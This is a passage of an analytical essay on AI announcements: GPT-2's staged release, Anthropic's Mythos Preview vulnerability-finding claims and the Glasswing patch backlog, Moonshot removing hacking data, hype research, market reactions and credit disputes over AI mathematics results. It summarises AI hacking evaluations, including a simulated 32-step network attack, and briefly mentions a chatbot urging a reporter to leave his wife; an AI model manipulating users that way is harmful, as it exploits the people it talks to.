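The Cornell researchers, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, had also compared GPT-2 with real journalism. In one group, 72% of people judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for New York Times articles. A person had selected some of the samples, as a propagandist would, so the result reflects the work of a human and a model together.

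OpenAI treated the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to release the full model. But the scores suggest that the August release mattered more, since credibility rose by 0.65 points with that release and by only 0.19 with the one in November. If the danger was convincing text, the August model already posed most of it. OpenAI released that model even though the company said in the same announcement that Cornell's early results had made it more cautious about releasing language models.

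Others were building their own versions of GPT-2 by then. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, said in June that he had reproduced the model, but he decided not to publish his version. Two days after OpenAI's August release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, published a replica as large as the full model. They trained it with about $50,000 of free cloud computing from Google and wanted to show that many others could do the same.

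OpenAI withheld its own full version for another eleven weeks. In November it acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, but said it had kept to its schedule to provide "a test case of a full staged release process". By then the delay could hardly protect anyone from this kind of model, so OpenAI was defending it as practice in staged release.

Other developers followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington adopted similar staged releases. AI21 Labs, a start-up, published only a smaller version of its own text generator. These groups might have been cautious anyway, but OpenAI's decision at least gave them a procedure to copy.

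OpenAI also used the time to build a detector, which caught about 95% of the full model's text. Suppose one article in 100 is machine-written and the detector also wrongly flags 5% of human articles. Among 10,000 articles, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so 84% of the flagged articles would be human-written. For this reason, OpenAI thought a usable detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. During the delay, the company learned that detection was hard but did not produce a defence.

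Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. But OpenAI found no strong evidence of actual misuse in those nine months, only some discussion of spam and fraudulent emails. This could mean the delay worked, the model was never very dangerous, or nobody noticed the misuse. The period after November is more informative, because anyone could then download the full model. CSET's later judgement that GPT-2 was "not especially risky" suggests withholding it prevented little harm.

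Shevlane's 42 interviews, conducted between 2019 and 2021, help explain why the method was hard to repeat. He found that people who wanted to limit the sharing of AI research had some minor successes, but progress was slow and both researchers and institutions resisted. His dissertation is about how people tried to govern research, and he deliberately doesn't assess how large the risks were. It therefore offers good evidence about norms but little about whether the delay protected anyone.

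He also studied GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, which OpenAI kept on its own servers. This gave the company much more control over how people used the model. Anthropic relied on the same kind of control when it restricted Mythos.

### Mythos and the evidence of danger

Before Anthropic announced Mythos, an error in a publishing system exposed a draft blog post warning that such models would outpace defenders, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Critics and supporters could both cite this leak, but Anthropic had written the draft for the public, so it doesn't show what the staff believed privately.

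Anthropic officially announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and people immediately compared it with GPT-2. InfoQ (2026) described a Reddit thread in which people recalled the earlier model while debating whether the news was hype. OpenAI had predicted that people would misuse GPT-2, whereas Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's claim was much easier to test, because the people who maintain a program can usually find out whether a reported flaw exists.

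Anthropic couldn't publish most of these flaws without helping attackers. It described some that maintainers had already patched, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. For many others it published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a text. Nobody can work out the text from the code, but changing a single letter would change the code. When Anthropic later publishes the description of a flaw, anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that the company hasn't altered the description, though the hash doesn't show that the flaw is real or serious.

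The UK AI Security Institute tested the model independently. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, and did so in three of ten attempts.

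Mythos Preview finished in three of its ten attempts, while Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, never finished. This is weak evidence that Mythos Preview is better, because if the two models had been equally likely to finish, Mythos Preview would still have had all three successes about one time in ten. Average progress is more informative because it uses every attempt. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 16. The simulated network had no staff or software defending it, so AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them.

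A competitor argued that Anthropic had exaggerated how much depended on the new model. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small, cheap models the snippets of code that contained flaws Anthropic had showcased. All eight detected one of the flaws. On a subtler one, only one model identified the whole problem, while most of the others missed important parts and one classified the code as secure.

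Fort acknowledged that he had made the task easier by choosing the right code, which Mythos Preview had to find in much larger programs. A reader then pointed out that one of the small models still reported a flaw after programmers had fixed it. Fort tested six models three times each on both versions. They found the flaw in all 18 tests of the original code, but they also raised a false alarm in 12 of the 18 tests of the repaired code. Three of the models reported a flaw every time, so their verdicts did not distinguish the repaired code from the original, even though they often explained the original flaw correctly.

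Fort's better evidence is the record of his company, AISLE. Since mid-2025, it had used a range of models to find over 180 confirmed flaws in more than 30 software projects. This shows that skilled people with good tools could already do much of what Anthropic described. The Decoder concluded from Fort's test and a similar one that public models were closer to Mythos Preview than Anthropic suggested, though Mythos might still be better at turning flaws into working attacks.

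By 22 May, outside security firms had checked enough findings to test Anthropic's original claim. Anthropic said the model had found 6,202 flaws it rated high or critical in open-source software (programs whose code anyone can read and reuse). The firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had reviewed 1,752 of them and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had said. If the rest are similar, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would be that serious. Anthropic's claim of thousands was therefore probably right, although the company made it before anyone had checked most of the flaws.

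### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. That was over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6, though it may also have searched harder the second time. These figures come from Anthropic's announcements, but Mozilla has little reason to invent hundreds of flaws in its own browser.

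Progress was much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) mocked the result as "23,019 whispers, 75 patches". The first number included every possible flaw the model had found, of any severity. The 75 patches fixed 14% of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Openwall (2026) quoted Anthropic's totals for all severities as 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches.

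VulnCheck, a company that sells data about software flaws, made the most detailed criticism in November. The researcher Patrick Garrity had wondered since Glasswing's launch whether the project was "an overhyped marketing campaign". In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he reported that Anthropic's public ledger marked only 217 flaws as fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) added that Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers.

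The totals that Anthropic (2026) published on its own dashboard show where the flaws got stuck.

| Stage | Number by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched, according to Anthropic's dashboard | 629 |
| Marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger | 217 |

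Dividing 217 by 37,966 gives a success rate of 0.6%, but maintainers can't fix flaws nobody has reported to them. The dashboard counts 629 patches, about 12% of the reported flaws. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared the two sources and concluded that the 217 are part of the 629. The dashboard includes every patch maintainers released after getting a report, even if they never replied to it.

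The ledger also seriously understates how fast maintainers are patching flaws. In September, Garrity (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the dashboard listed 421 patches and the ledger 202 fixes. By November, the dashboard's figure had risen by 208 and the ledger's by only 15. Garrity suspects that Anthropic doesn't review the ledger carefully. Delay may also explain part of the gap, since Anthropic reveals a flaw's details only some time after the patch.

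Even by the more favourable count, 4,458 reported flaws have no known patch. Anthropic says its models find flaws faster than people can check and report them. It had promised $100 million in Mythos Preview credits but donated only $4 million to open-source security organisations. The credits pay for finding flaws but also introduce customers to Anthropic's product. More money for maintainers would have done more to clear the backlog.

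Many of the reports also take up maintainers' time without helping them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 described no vulnerability. Six were minor, and nine had not yet been judged. Anthropic says that 94.2% of findings are real, but that percentage covers only findings that outside firms have reviewed. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports (63%) to maintainers without that review, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for everything. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the 94.2% also includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't consider worth fixing.

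Claude also tends to overrate the severity of the flaws it finds. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

KIberblick runs its own small flaw-finding service and claims a better record than Anthropic's. It checked every finding before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 reports. The comparison isn't quite fair to Anthropic, because a service that sends eight reports to each project gets more attention for each one. But it supports the view that careful checking matters more than the number of flaws a model can find.

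VulnCheck's count is therefore good evidence that Glasswing had fixed few of the open-source flaws it found. The count doesn't cover the whole project, because the ledger omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco found and patched in their own products. It also doesn't show that Mythos was harmless. If thousands of real flaws remain unpatched, an attacker with a similar model could find them too, which is a reason to be more cautious about releasing such models.

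Garrity also argues that the danger was exaggerated because attackers have exploited only two of the 442 publicly recorded flaws that he credits Anthropic with reporting. But exploitation would also be low if defenders had fixed the flaws in time. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing how often attackers exploit similar flaws that Anthropic didn't report.

### How long the restriction lasted

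Rivals caught up with Mythos Preview sooner than they had with GPT-2. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both far exceeded that trend. By the end of June, Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reported that several security tools rivalled Mythos at finding and exploiting unknown flaws. AISLE, for example, had found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl.

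Anthropic was meanwhile expanding Project Glasswing beyond its roughly 50 initial partners, Davison (2026) reported in early June in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*. On 9 June, the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public with the hacking safeguards described earlier, according to mythos.one's *Claude Mythos Release Date and What We Know So Far*.

The public had therefore waited nine weeks for a model of this class, compared with nearly nine months for the full GPT-2. Under Commey's illustrative assumptions about how quickly attackers find substitutes, a nine-week window would let defenders who need six months on average finish before the attackers in only 27% of cases. Nine weeks would have been too short to help much if Fable 5 had given everyone the full hacking ability, but its safeguards let defenders keep some of their advantage after June.

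Anthropic's timing depended on those safeguards, and it had set no target for how many flaws maintainers should fix first. This policy was reasonable if the safeguards worked. But it means the nine weeks measure how long Anthropic took to build protections for its product, and they ended long before maintainers had caught up.

Axios reported that the Trump administration then shut down access to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, and later let Anthropic restore it for a limited group of approved organisations. The administration also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview. Officials had no model to sell, so their intervention is some evidence that the danger was real. But it is not fully independent, because Anthropic had been briefing them about Mythos since before the April announcement.

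Anthropic has since turned the temporary restriction into a lasting system. In October it introduced three levels of access for security professionals, who can apply for models that block fewer hacking requests. Supporters who defend this arrangement as a head start for patching now also have to argue that Anthropic can tell defenders from attackers, and that attackers won't soon get the same ability elsewhere.

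### Moonshot removes some of the ability

A developer can also try to make the model itself less dangerous. The Chinese company Moonshot said in October 2026 that it had removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model.

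Moonshot therefore gave up 9.5 points of a 57.5-point improvement, or about a sixth. The new model remained far better at hacking than the old one, so "cut its hacking skills" could mislead someone who read only the headline. Reducing those skills mattered more for Moonshot than it would have for Anthropic, because Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November and so can't restrict who uses it. However, someone with enough skill and computing power could train it on the missing material.

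The announcement had mixed value as advertising. Moonshot told customers it could build a model that scored 90.5%, but sold them one that scored 81%. Outsiders can test the published model, but they would need the unreduced version to check how much ability the company had removed. Still, a company that wanted only the most impressive score would have left the material in.

### Separating protection from publicity

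Anthropic and several partners had been using Mythos Preview for weeks before the April announcement and could have kept finding and patching flaws in secret. The announcement's protective purpose was to warn everyone else. It also gave Anthropic publicity, and the company used it to claim the highest coding scores of any model and to list the price partners would pay once their free credits ran out. Those details would help a customer choose a coding model but wouldn't help a hospital prepare for cyberattacks.

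Some of the protection came from a product that Anthropic sells. In May, Anthropic reported that customers had used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in the three weeks since the launch of Claude Security, a product for businesses. That is more than three times the number of open-source patches that its dashboard listed in November. The product made businesses safer and also gained Anthropic customers, and neither effect is evidence against the other.

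A company's priorities are easier to judge from decisions in which protection and publicity conflict. A company that cares mainly about publicity would hide disappointing results. Anthropic published the ledger that Garrity used to criticise it, and in November it lowered three of its totals after finding that many reported flaws were duplicates. But a company concerned only with protection would probably have spent more on maintainers and sent them fewer unchecked reports. OpenAI's record with GPT-2 is mixed too. It published Cornell's results and its own doubts about the detector, but it let journalists try the model before independent researchers could.

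These decisions are evidence about motives, but to find out whether a restriction protects people, researchers would have to compare what happens with and without it. Anthropic already has more findings than it can report, so it could report equally serious flaws in random order as capacity allows. Researchers could then compare flaws maintainers heard about early with similar ones they heard about late. The average wait would be no longer than it is now.

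Attackers exploit these flaws too rarely for researchers to compare exploitation rates between the groups. Garrity found exploitation in 2 of 442 cases, or 0.45%. If early reporting halved that rate, researchers would need roughly 10,000 flaws in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level. Anthropic had reported only about 5,000 in total. Researchers could get an answer sooner by measuring how long each flaw stayed unpatched, or how often someone else found a flaw first. Garrity has already found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

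A planned change to Anthropic's disclosure policy may soon allow a less controlled comparison. The company normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes the details of a flaw. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), it plans to introduce a 30-day period for high- and critical-severity flaws in January 2027. If maintainers then start patching much faster, they probably had spare capacity and lacked urgency. If they don't, the shorter period will expose more unpatched flaws to attackers, and the case for giving maintainers people and money will be stronger.

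## Do announcements change what the public expects?

Critics of AI companies and supporters of early warning both assume that announcements change what people expect. If announcements didn't, hype would do little harm and warnings would give nobody time to prepare. Researchers have looked for such changes in newspapers, share prices and online discussions. They find many changes around a launch, but it is difficult to tell how much is due to the announcement and how much to the product.

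### How a promise gathers support

The sociology of expectations studies how claims about the future affect what people do now. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) suggest looking "at" the future instead of "into" it, which means asking how people use a forecast before asking whether it is right. They cite van Lente's observation that a technological promise can "mobilise attention, guide efforts and legitimate actions".

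Suppose a company announces that its next model will do most office work. Investors who believe this give it money, which it spends on chips and researchers. A rival that doubts the claim may build a similar model anyway, because it would lose its customers if the claim were true. Governments see several large companies spending heavily and take this as a sign that the technology is coming. Even a sceptic then has reason to plan for it, and the promise may come true partly because so many people acted as if it would.

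Promises also fail. Brown and Michael used interviews, focus groups and two decades of documents to study xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissue in human patients. They describe biotechnology as swinging between revolutionary hopes and despair, and note that failed expectations have sometimes badly damaged the credibility of whole professions. People remember these failures and use them to judge the next promise, as they did when they compared Claude Mythos Preview with GPT-2. But they also tend to remember their earlier expectations as closer to what happened than they were. Records from 2022 are therefore a better guide to what people expected of ChatGPT that year than their answers now.

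The Expectations Network, a group of scholars founded in 2002, holds that early hype is often "vastly disproportionate to eventual outcomes". Its examples include stem cells and nanotechnology. AI may not follow the same pattern, since models have already surpassed some claims that critics dismissed as hype. The group's theory also gives no way to measure how much any one announcement matters. It explains both promises that succeed and promises that fail, so individual case studies can illustrate it but hardly test it.

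### How ChatGPT was hyped

In *Ask Me Anything*, published in the International Journal of Communication, Bareis (2026) applied this kind of analysis to ChatGPT. He examined the websites of six chatbots, public statements by 17 prominent technology figures, and 86 New York Times articles, all from between November 2022 and August 2024. He looked for recurring metaphors, stories and theatrical techniques, and identified four themes that built on one another.

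The companies presented chatbots as sources of knowledge. ChatGPT's opening page told users to "Ask me anything", although the model couldn't look anything up at the time and often invented facts. Journalists and users then became fascinated with the chatbots' uncanny side, especially after a New York Times reporter published a conversation in which Microsoft's chatbot urged him to leave his wife. Journalists also described the competition between technology companies as a battle. In 2023, open letters warned that AI might cause human extinction.

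The New York Times also shaped this story. Bareis found that it used the language of battle more than company executives did. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the newspaper that the word "race" sometimes concerned him. Google still competed. Geoffrey Hinton, who worked there at the time, explained that a company that wants profits couldn't let Microsoft's chatbot replace its search engine. This is the step in the theory where a rival has to act whatever it thinks of the promise.

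Bareis shows what story the public was told, but not how many people believed it. He doesn't say how many articles used each theme, and he selected articles that focused on what chatbots could do. He also defines hype as exaggerated and implausible, so when he calls the extinction warnings hype, he assumes they are wrong.

Publicity doesn't seem to have been the main cause of the excitement about ChatGPT. Meta had released a chatbot called BlenderBot three months earlier. It made similar factual errors and came from a far better-known company, but it flopped. ChatGPT had 100 million users by February 2023, and they could form an opinion of it without reading any announcement.

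### How closely the news follows the companies

*Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) found that a large share of Brazilian coverage echoed technology companies' agendas, for example by reporting new products. Product stories were even more dominant in the two specialist technology outlets it analysed. An earlier analysis it cites found that five such outlets each published an average of 50 articles a day. At that pace, reporters have little time to do more than rewrite press releases.

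Other research suggests that companies strongly influence the news. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) cites earlier work in which journalists favoured industry experts over academics. However, *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024), which covers 703 English-language outlets, found a more reserved tone in stories about regulation and security, which suggests that journalists who get their news from companies don't always share the companies' enthusiasm.

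These findings are correlations. Newspapers may cover a launch because the company promoted it well or because the model is important, and counting articles doesn't show which. Researchers could learn more by checking how many launch stories contain a fact or quotation that didn't come from the company.

Public attention can also peak days after an announcement. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) dates the peak of mainstream attention to 27 January, when DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's US App Store and technology shares were falling. By then people were reacting to the app and to each other as well as to the company's claims.

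### Rumours before a launch

People can also form expectations of a model before its developer has said anything about it. In August 2026, Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* described how this happens on the social network X. A leaker known as "leo", who has more than 34,000 followers, posts a claim. "Chubby", an account with more than 130,000 followers, passes it on, and investors and executives add their own theories. Others examine the companies' software for signs of unreleased features.

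Some rumours about unreleased models are right. People noticed that Anthropic seemed to be testing Claude Fable 5.1, which it later released. Others are guesses that sound more certain each time someone repeats them. The founder of SemiAnalysis, a research firm, theorised that Anthropic had finished training Mythos 2 and was using it to train Mythos 3, and AI news accounts were soon sharing this with siren emojis. When an OpenAI employee posted about the company's coding product, some readers used numerology to predict when GPT-6 Astra would launch.

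Such rumours give a developer free publicity, and it doesn't have to answer for them if they are false. It is more responsible for hints from its own executives. Before OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, Sam Altman spoke of being "scared" of what it could do, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI*. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes "months of teasing". Nobody can test a claim that an executive is scared, but people who hear it will probably expect something extraordinary.

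### What happens to share prices

Market prices record what investors expected at the time, so hindsight can't distort the record. In an event study, researchers compare how prices moved around an event with how they normally move.

Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, compared companies by whether their employees do work that generative AI might do. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, ranked companies by how closely their shares had recently followed growth in the use of AI. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compared the launch of DeepSeek R1 with the July 2026 launch of Moonshot's Kimi K3.

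Two other studies used the yields on US government bonds, the annual returns investors get for holding them. These bonds don't depend on any AI company's profits, but their yields should change if investors come to expect AI to transform the whole economy. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined major releases by four American developers between November 2022 and December 2025. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) extended an earlier version of that study to many more open-weight models.

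| Study | Launches | Change around launch | Can it show cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisfeldt and colleagues | ChatGPT | Companies with exposed workforces gained 5% relative to others in two weeks | Weakly, because it is a single event |
| Borri and colleagues | 29 by leading developers | The most exposed companies beat the least exposed by 1.7% over five days, or 0.9% after adjusting for other influences on returns | No, it is a correlation |
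| Taboga | DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3 | Nvidia's shares fell 17.0% and 4.6% | No, other major news came out on the same days |
| Andrews and Farboodi | 30 | Long-term yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points | Only if launch dates are as good as random |
| Björkegren | 47 | Yields fell by about 0.1 points around closed models and rose by about 0.1 around open ones | Only on the same assumption |

Andrews and Farboodi tested whether chance could explain their result by comparing the real launch dates with randomly chosen dates in the same year. Changes as large as the real ones were rare on the random dates. But companies choose their launch dates, and might favor periods when prices are already moving for other reasons. Yields also began to fall before the launches, and Borri and colleagues saw a similar early movement in shares. Leaks and early testers could explain this, in which case expectations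 were changing before the official announcement.

The fall in yields is also puzzling. Investors have less reason to save if they expect AI to make everyone richer or fear it will cause extinction, so either belief should raise yields. Andrews and Farboodi suggest several explanations, including that AI enriches people who like to put their savings in safe bonds. Björkegren points out that the estimates in the earlier version of their study, added up, would mean that the releases of 2023 and 2024 lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points. That seems too much, given that yields averaged about 4.25% at the time. When he combined open and closed models, the net effect was roughly zero.

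The two bond studies also disagree about whether yields respond differently to good news about AI. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell mainly around launches after which users of Metaculus, a forecasting site, expected general AI sooner. Björkegren found no meaningful difference between such launches and others. The studies therefore provide some evidence that investors react to launches, but not that launches make them expect more from AI.

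Taboga's comparison shows more clearly what investors were reacting to, because different companies had the largest losses each time. After R1, they were companies that supply computing power. DeepSeek had reported a training cost of only about $5.6 million for the underlying model, excluding earlier research, and investors worried that developers would need fewer chips. After Kimi K3, which had no comparable cost advantage, the largest losses were at two rival Chinese developers, Zhipu AI (35.1%) and MiniMax (17.1%). This pattern suggests that investors responded to the content of the claims and not just to the excitement. They may still have drawn the wrong conclusion about R1, since the cost figures were mostly DeepSeek's own, later analyses questioned them, and demand for AI chips didn't decline over the next eighteen months.

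Much of what investors learn about AI doesn't come from launches. Borri and colleagues found that the most exposed companies beat the least exposed by 0.60% a week on average. When they left out the weeks in which leading developers released models, the gap was still 0.34%.

Even a perfect event study of launches would measure the combined effect of the announcement, the price and the product. Researchers could isolate the announcement's effect by studying days when a company described a model that the public couldn't use, such as OpenAI's demonstration of o3 in December 2024 or its warning about Astra in August 2026.

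### Waiting for features they had seen on stage

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, it demonstrated live spoken conversation and the use of a camera, but these features weren't yet available to most users.

Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, collected 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums about AI, written between October 2022 and December 2025. They used language models to label each post's opinions and themes, and compared the periods before and after each launch. After the GPT-4o launch, people kept asking why they couldn't use what OpenAI had shown. The share of posts about unmet expectations rose by 19.4 percentage points, the largest change in any theme in the data.

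In their posts, people were asking for particular features that they knew about only from the demonstration. This shows a cause, whereas a before-and-after comparison normally shows only a correlation, and it is the strongest evidence that an announcement, and not the product, changed what people expected. The evidence covers only people who discuss AI on Reddit, who are probably more interested in technology than the general public.

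Other launches in the same data show how much the product affects public reaction. When Anthropic released Claude 4 together with a coding tool that anyone could use, the share of negative posts fell by 10.5 points. After DeepSeek released R1, the share rose by 16.0 points, partly because so many people tried the model that it kept failing to respond.

### GPT-5 and the slowdown that wasn't

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, Sam Altman promised even free users the equivalent of Ph.D.-level intelligence. According to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025), the model "landed with a thud" despite strong benchmark scores, and users complained that it struggled with basic tasks. The software that chose which version of the model answered each question was faulty. OpenAI had also removed older models that people liked, though it soon brought back GPT-4o. Altman admitted that the company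 had mishandled the launch (Roytburg, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*, 2025).

Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points around this launch. Many complaints were about disrupted work or the loss of GPT-4o, which some users considered a companion. These were reasons to be angry with OpenAI, but they had little to do with how fast AI was improving.

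Some commentators nevertheless concluded that progress had stalled. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, wrote, "We have reached a point of diminishing returns". David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said that the world might be in a "best case scenario", with the leading models scoring about the same, and that predictions of mass job losses were as overhyped as AGI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5*, called this a "Reverse DeepSeek Moment" and worried that decision makers in Washington would get a false impression of AI progress.

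GPT-5's launch was poor evidence of a slowdown. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* quotes Rohan Pandey, who had worked on the model, explaining that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 100 times more computing power in their main training than their predecessors, but GPT-5 did not. OpenAI had taught people to expect a leap from each new number. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* argues that OpenAI should have saved the name for a bigger model. It adds that GPT-5 fitted the existing trend on the research group METR's widely used measure of how long a task AI can complete. Nine months after the launch, another OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture.

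The effect on officials is less certain than these accounts suggest. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalls that in February 2025, six months before GPT-5, Vice President JD Vance was already dismissing "hand-wringing about safety", and many Trump officials thought the fears were overstated. GPT-5 may have given Sacks a good argument for what he already believed. There is better evidence of an effect on commentators who described changing their minds. Transformer's writer first called GPT-5 a "surprisingly incremental release", then decided he had been too hasty.

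This episode is a problem for the argument that gradual releases help society adjust, because people judge a model partly against what they were promised. When a company promises too much, a decent model can leave people expecting less progress than the evidence supports. Underestimating progress can be just as harmful as hype to anyone trying to prepare.

### What opinion polls can't show

In a 2026 poll, 64% of US adults said that AI was developing too fast. The question combines a belief about speed with a judgement about whether that speed is desirable. Someone who expects little from AI could still think it is developing too fast, for instance because schools haven't decided what to do about chatbots. The result therefore doesn't show what people expect AI to be able to do next year, or whether two years of dramatic announcements had convinced them that it was advancing rapidly.

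The poll also can't show where the opinion came from. Many respondents have used AI products, many have heard critics warn about jobs, electricity bills or extinction, and some know an employer who has introduced AI. People who follow company announcements are more likely to have had these experiences, so a pollster who found that they worry more couldn't be sure the announcements were the cause. Interviewing the same people before and after a launch would help, but they would still encounter the product and the critics as well as the announcement.

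An experiment could separate these influences. Researchers could randomly assign people to read a real launch post, the same post with the test conditions and failures included, or an unrelated article, and then ask them what they expect AI to do within a year. Because the assignment would be random, a difference between the groups would be an effect of the text. To detect a change from 64% to 69% in the answer to a yes-or-no question, they would need about 1,400 people in each group, which an ordinary polling company could recruit. They would also have to ask the same people again a few weeks later, because an impression from one post may fade quickly.

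## Who gets credit, and who may announce first?

Announcements can also give people the wrong impression of who did the work. Four OpenAI announcements about mathematics between July 2025 and September 2026 led to complaints about credit or timing. Critics accused the company of ignoring organisers who had asked for a delay, leaving out references, understating a field's progress, and racing two mathematicians who hadn't yet published. Some of these complaints are much better supported than others.

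### A gold medal announced early

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest where school students write proofs for six hard problems. On 19 July 2025, the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced that an experimental model had reached the gold-medal standard under the students' time limits. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) reports that the model solved five problems and earned 35 of 42 points. Of the 630 students, 26 scored higher.

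The next day Harmonic, another AI company, said the organisers had asked it and the other leading companies taking part to hold their results until 28 July. Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's model, replied that OpenAI hadn't been in touch with the Olympiad, but that he had told one organiser about the post beforehand. He said that person had asked him only to wait until after the closing ceremony, "to respect the kids", and that OpenAI had done so. Edwards (2025) reports in *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* that an Olympiad coordinator told an X user that OpenAI had posted before the ceremony, and called its behaviour "rude and inappropriate".

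The coordinator also complained that OpenAI wasn't among the companies that had cooperated with the Olympiad on testing. This is consistent with Brown's claim that OpenAI had never agreed to wait until 28 July. If he is right, OpenAI broke no agreement, though its announcement could still have been inconsiderate to teenagers who had just won medals. The ceremony's timetable and the time of the post should settle whether OpenAI at least waited for the ceremony.

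Google DeepMind, whose system also scored 35, had planned to announce its results on 28 July. After OpenAI's post, it moved its announcement forward to 21 July. Harmonic planned to keep to 28 July, nine days after OpenAI. An embargo between competitors is fragile because the company that waits longest gets the least attention, and one company outside the agreement can take attention from all the others by announcing first.

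OpenAI had also arranged its own marking. Three former medallists graded the proofs independently, and a solution counted only if they all agreed. The choice of markers matters more here than for most scores because the model's 35 points were the minimum for gold, so it would have missed the medal if an official marker had taken off a single point. OpenAI did publish the proofs, so anyone who doubted the marks could read them.

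### Missing references in the unit distance proof

OpenAI prepared its announcement of 20 May 2026 more carefully. It gave several outside mathematicians early access to its disproof of the unit distance conjecture and published their comments with the result. Timothy Gowers called the solution "a milestone in AI mathematics". Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto wrote that it was the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found exciting in itself. A specialist who had seen Kevin Weil's 2025 post about GPT-5 in advance would probably have caught his mistake.

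The comments let readers hear from experts on the first day. This partly addresses the Leiden Declaration's complaint that companies announce results before mathematicians can evaluate them, though OpenAI still chose the experts and the date.

Melanie Matchett Wood, a mathematician at Harvard, told Scientific American that the proof didn't credit very similar ideas that she and others had recognised in the literature. She said that if a human who knew those results had left them out, "that would be professional malpractice" (*OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*). She was describing how AI systems tend to present every idea as their own, and wasn't accusing anyone of malpractice.

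A human author can usually remember which papers helped. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, OpenAI said the proof came from a general-purpose model it had tried on a collection of Erdős problems, not one built for this problem. People therefore had to look for the proof's sources afterward, and by May OpenAI had good reason to know that this step was necessary.

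Other mathematicians could build on the proof quickly because OpenAI had published it. By August the company could list five follow-up papers, including one that disproved another well-known conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

### Ten results and a decade without progress

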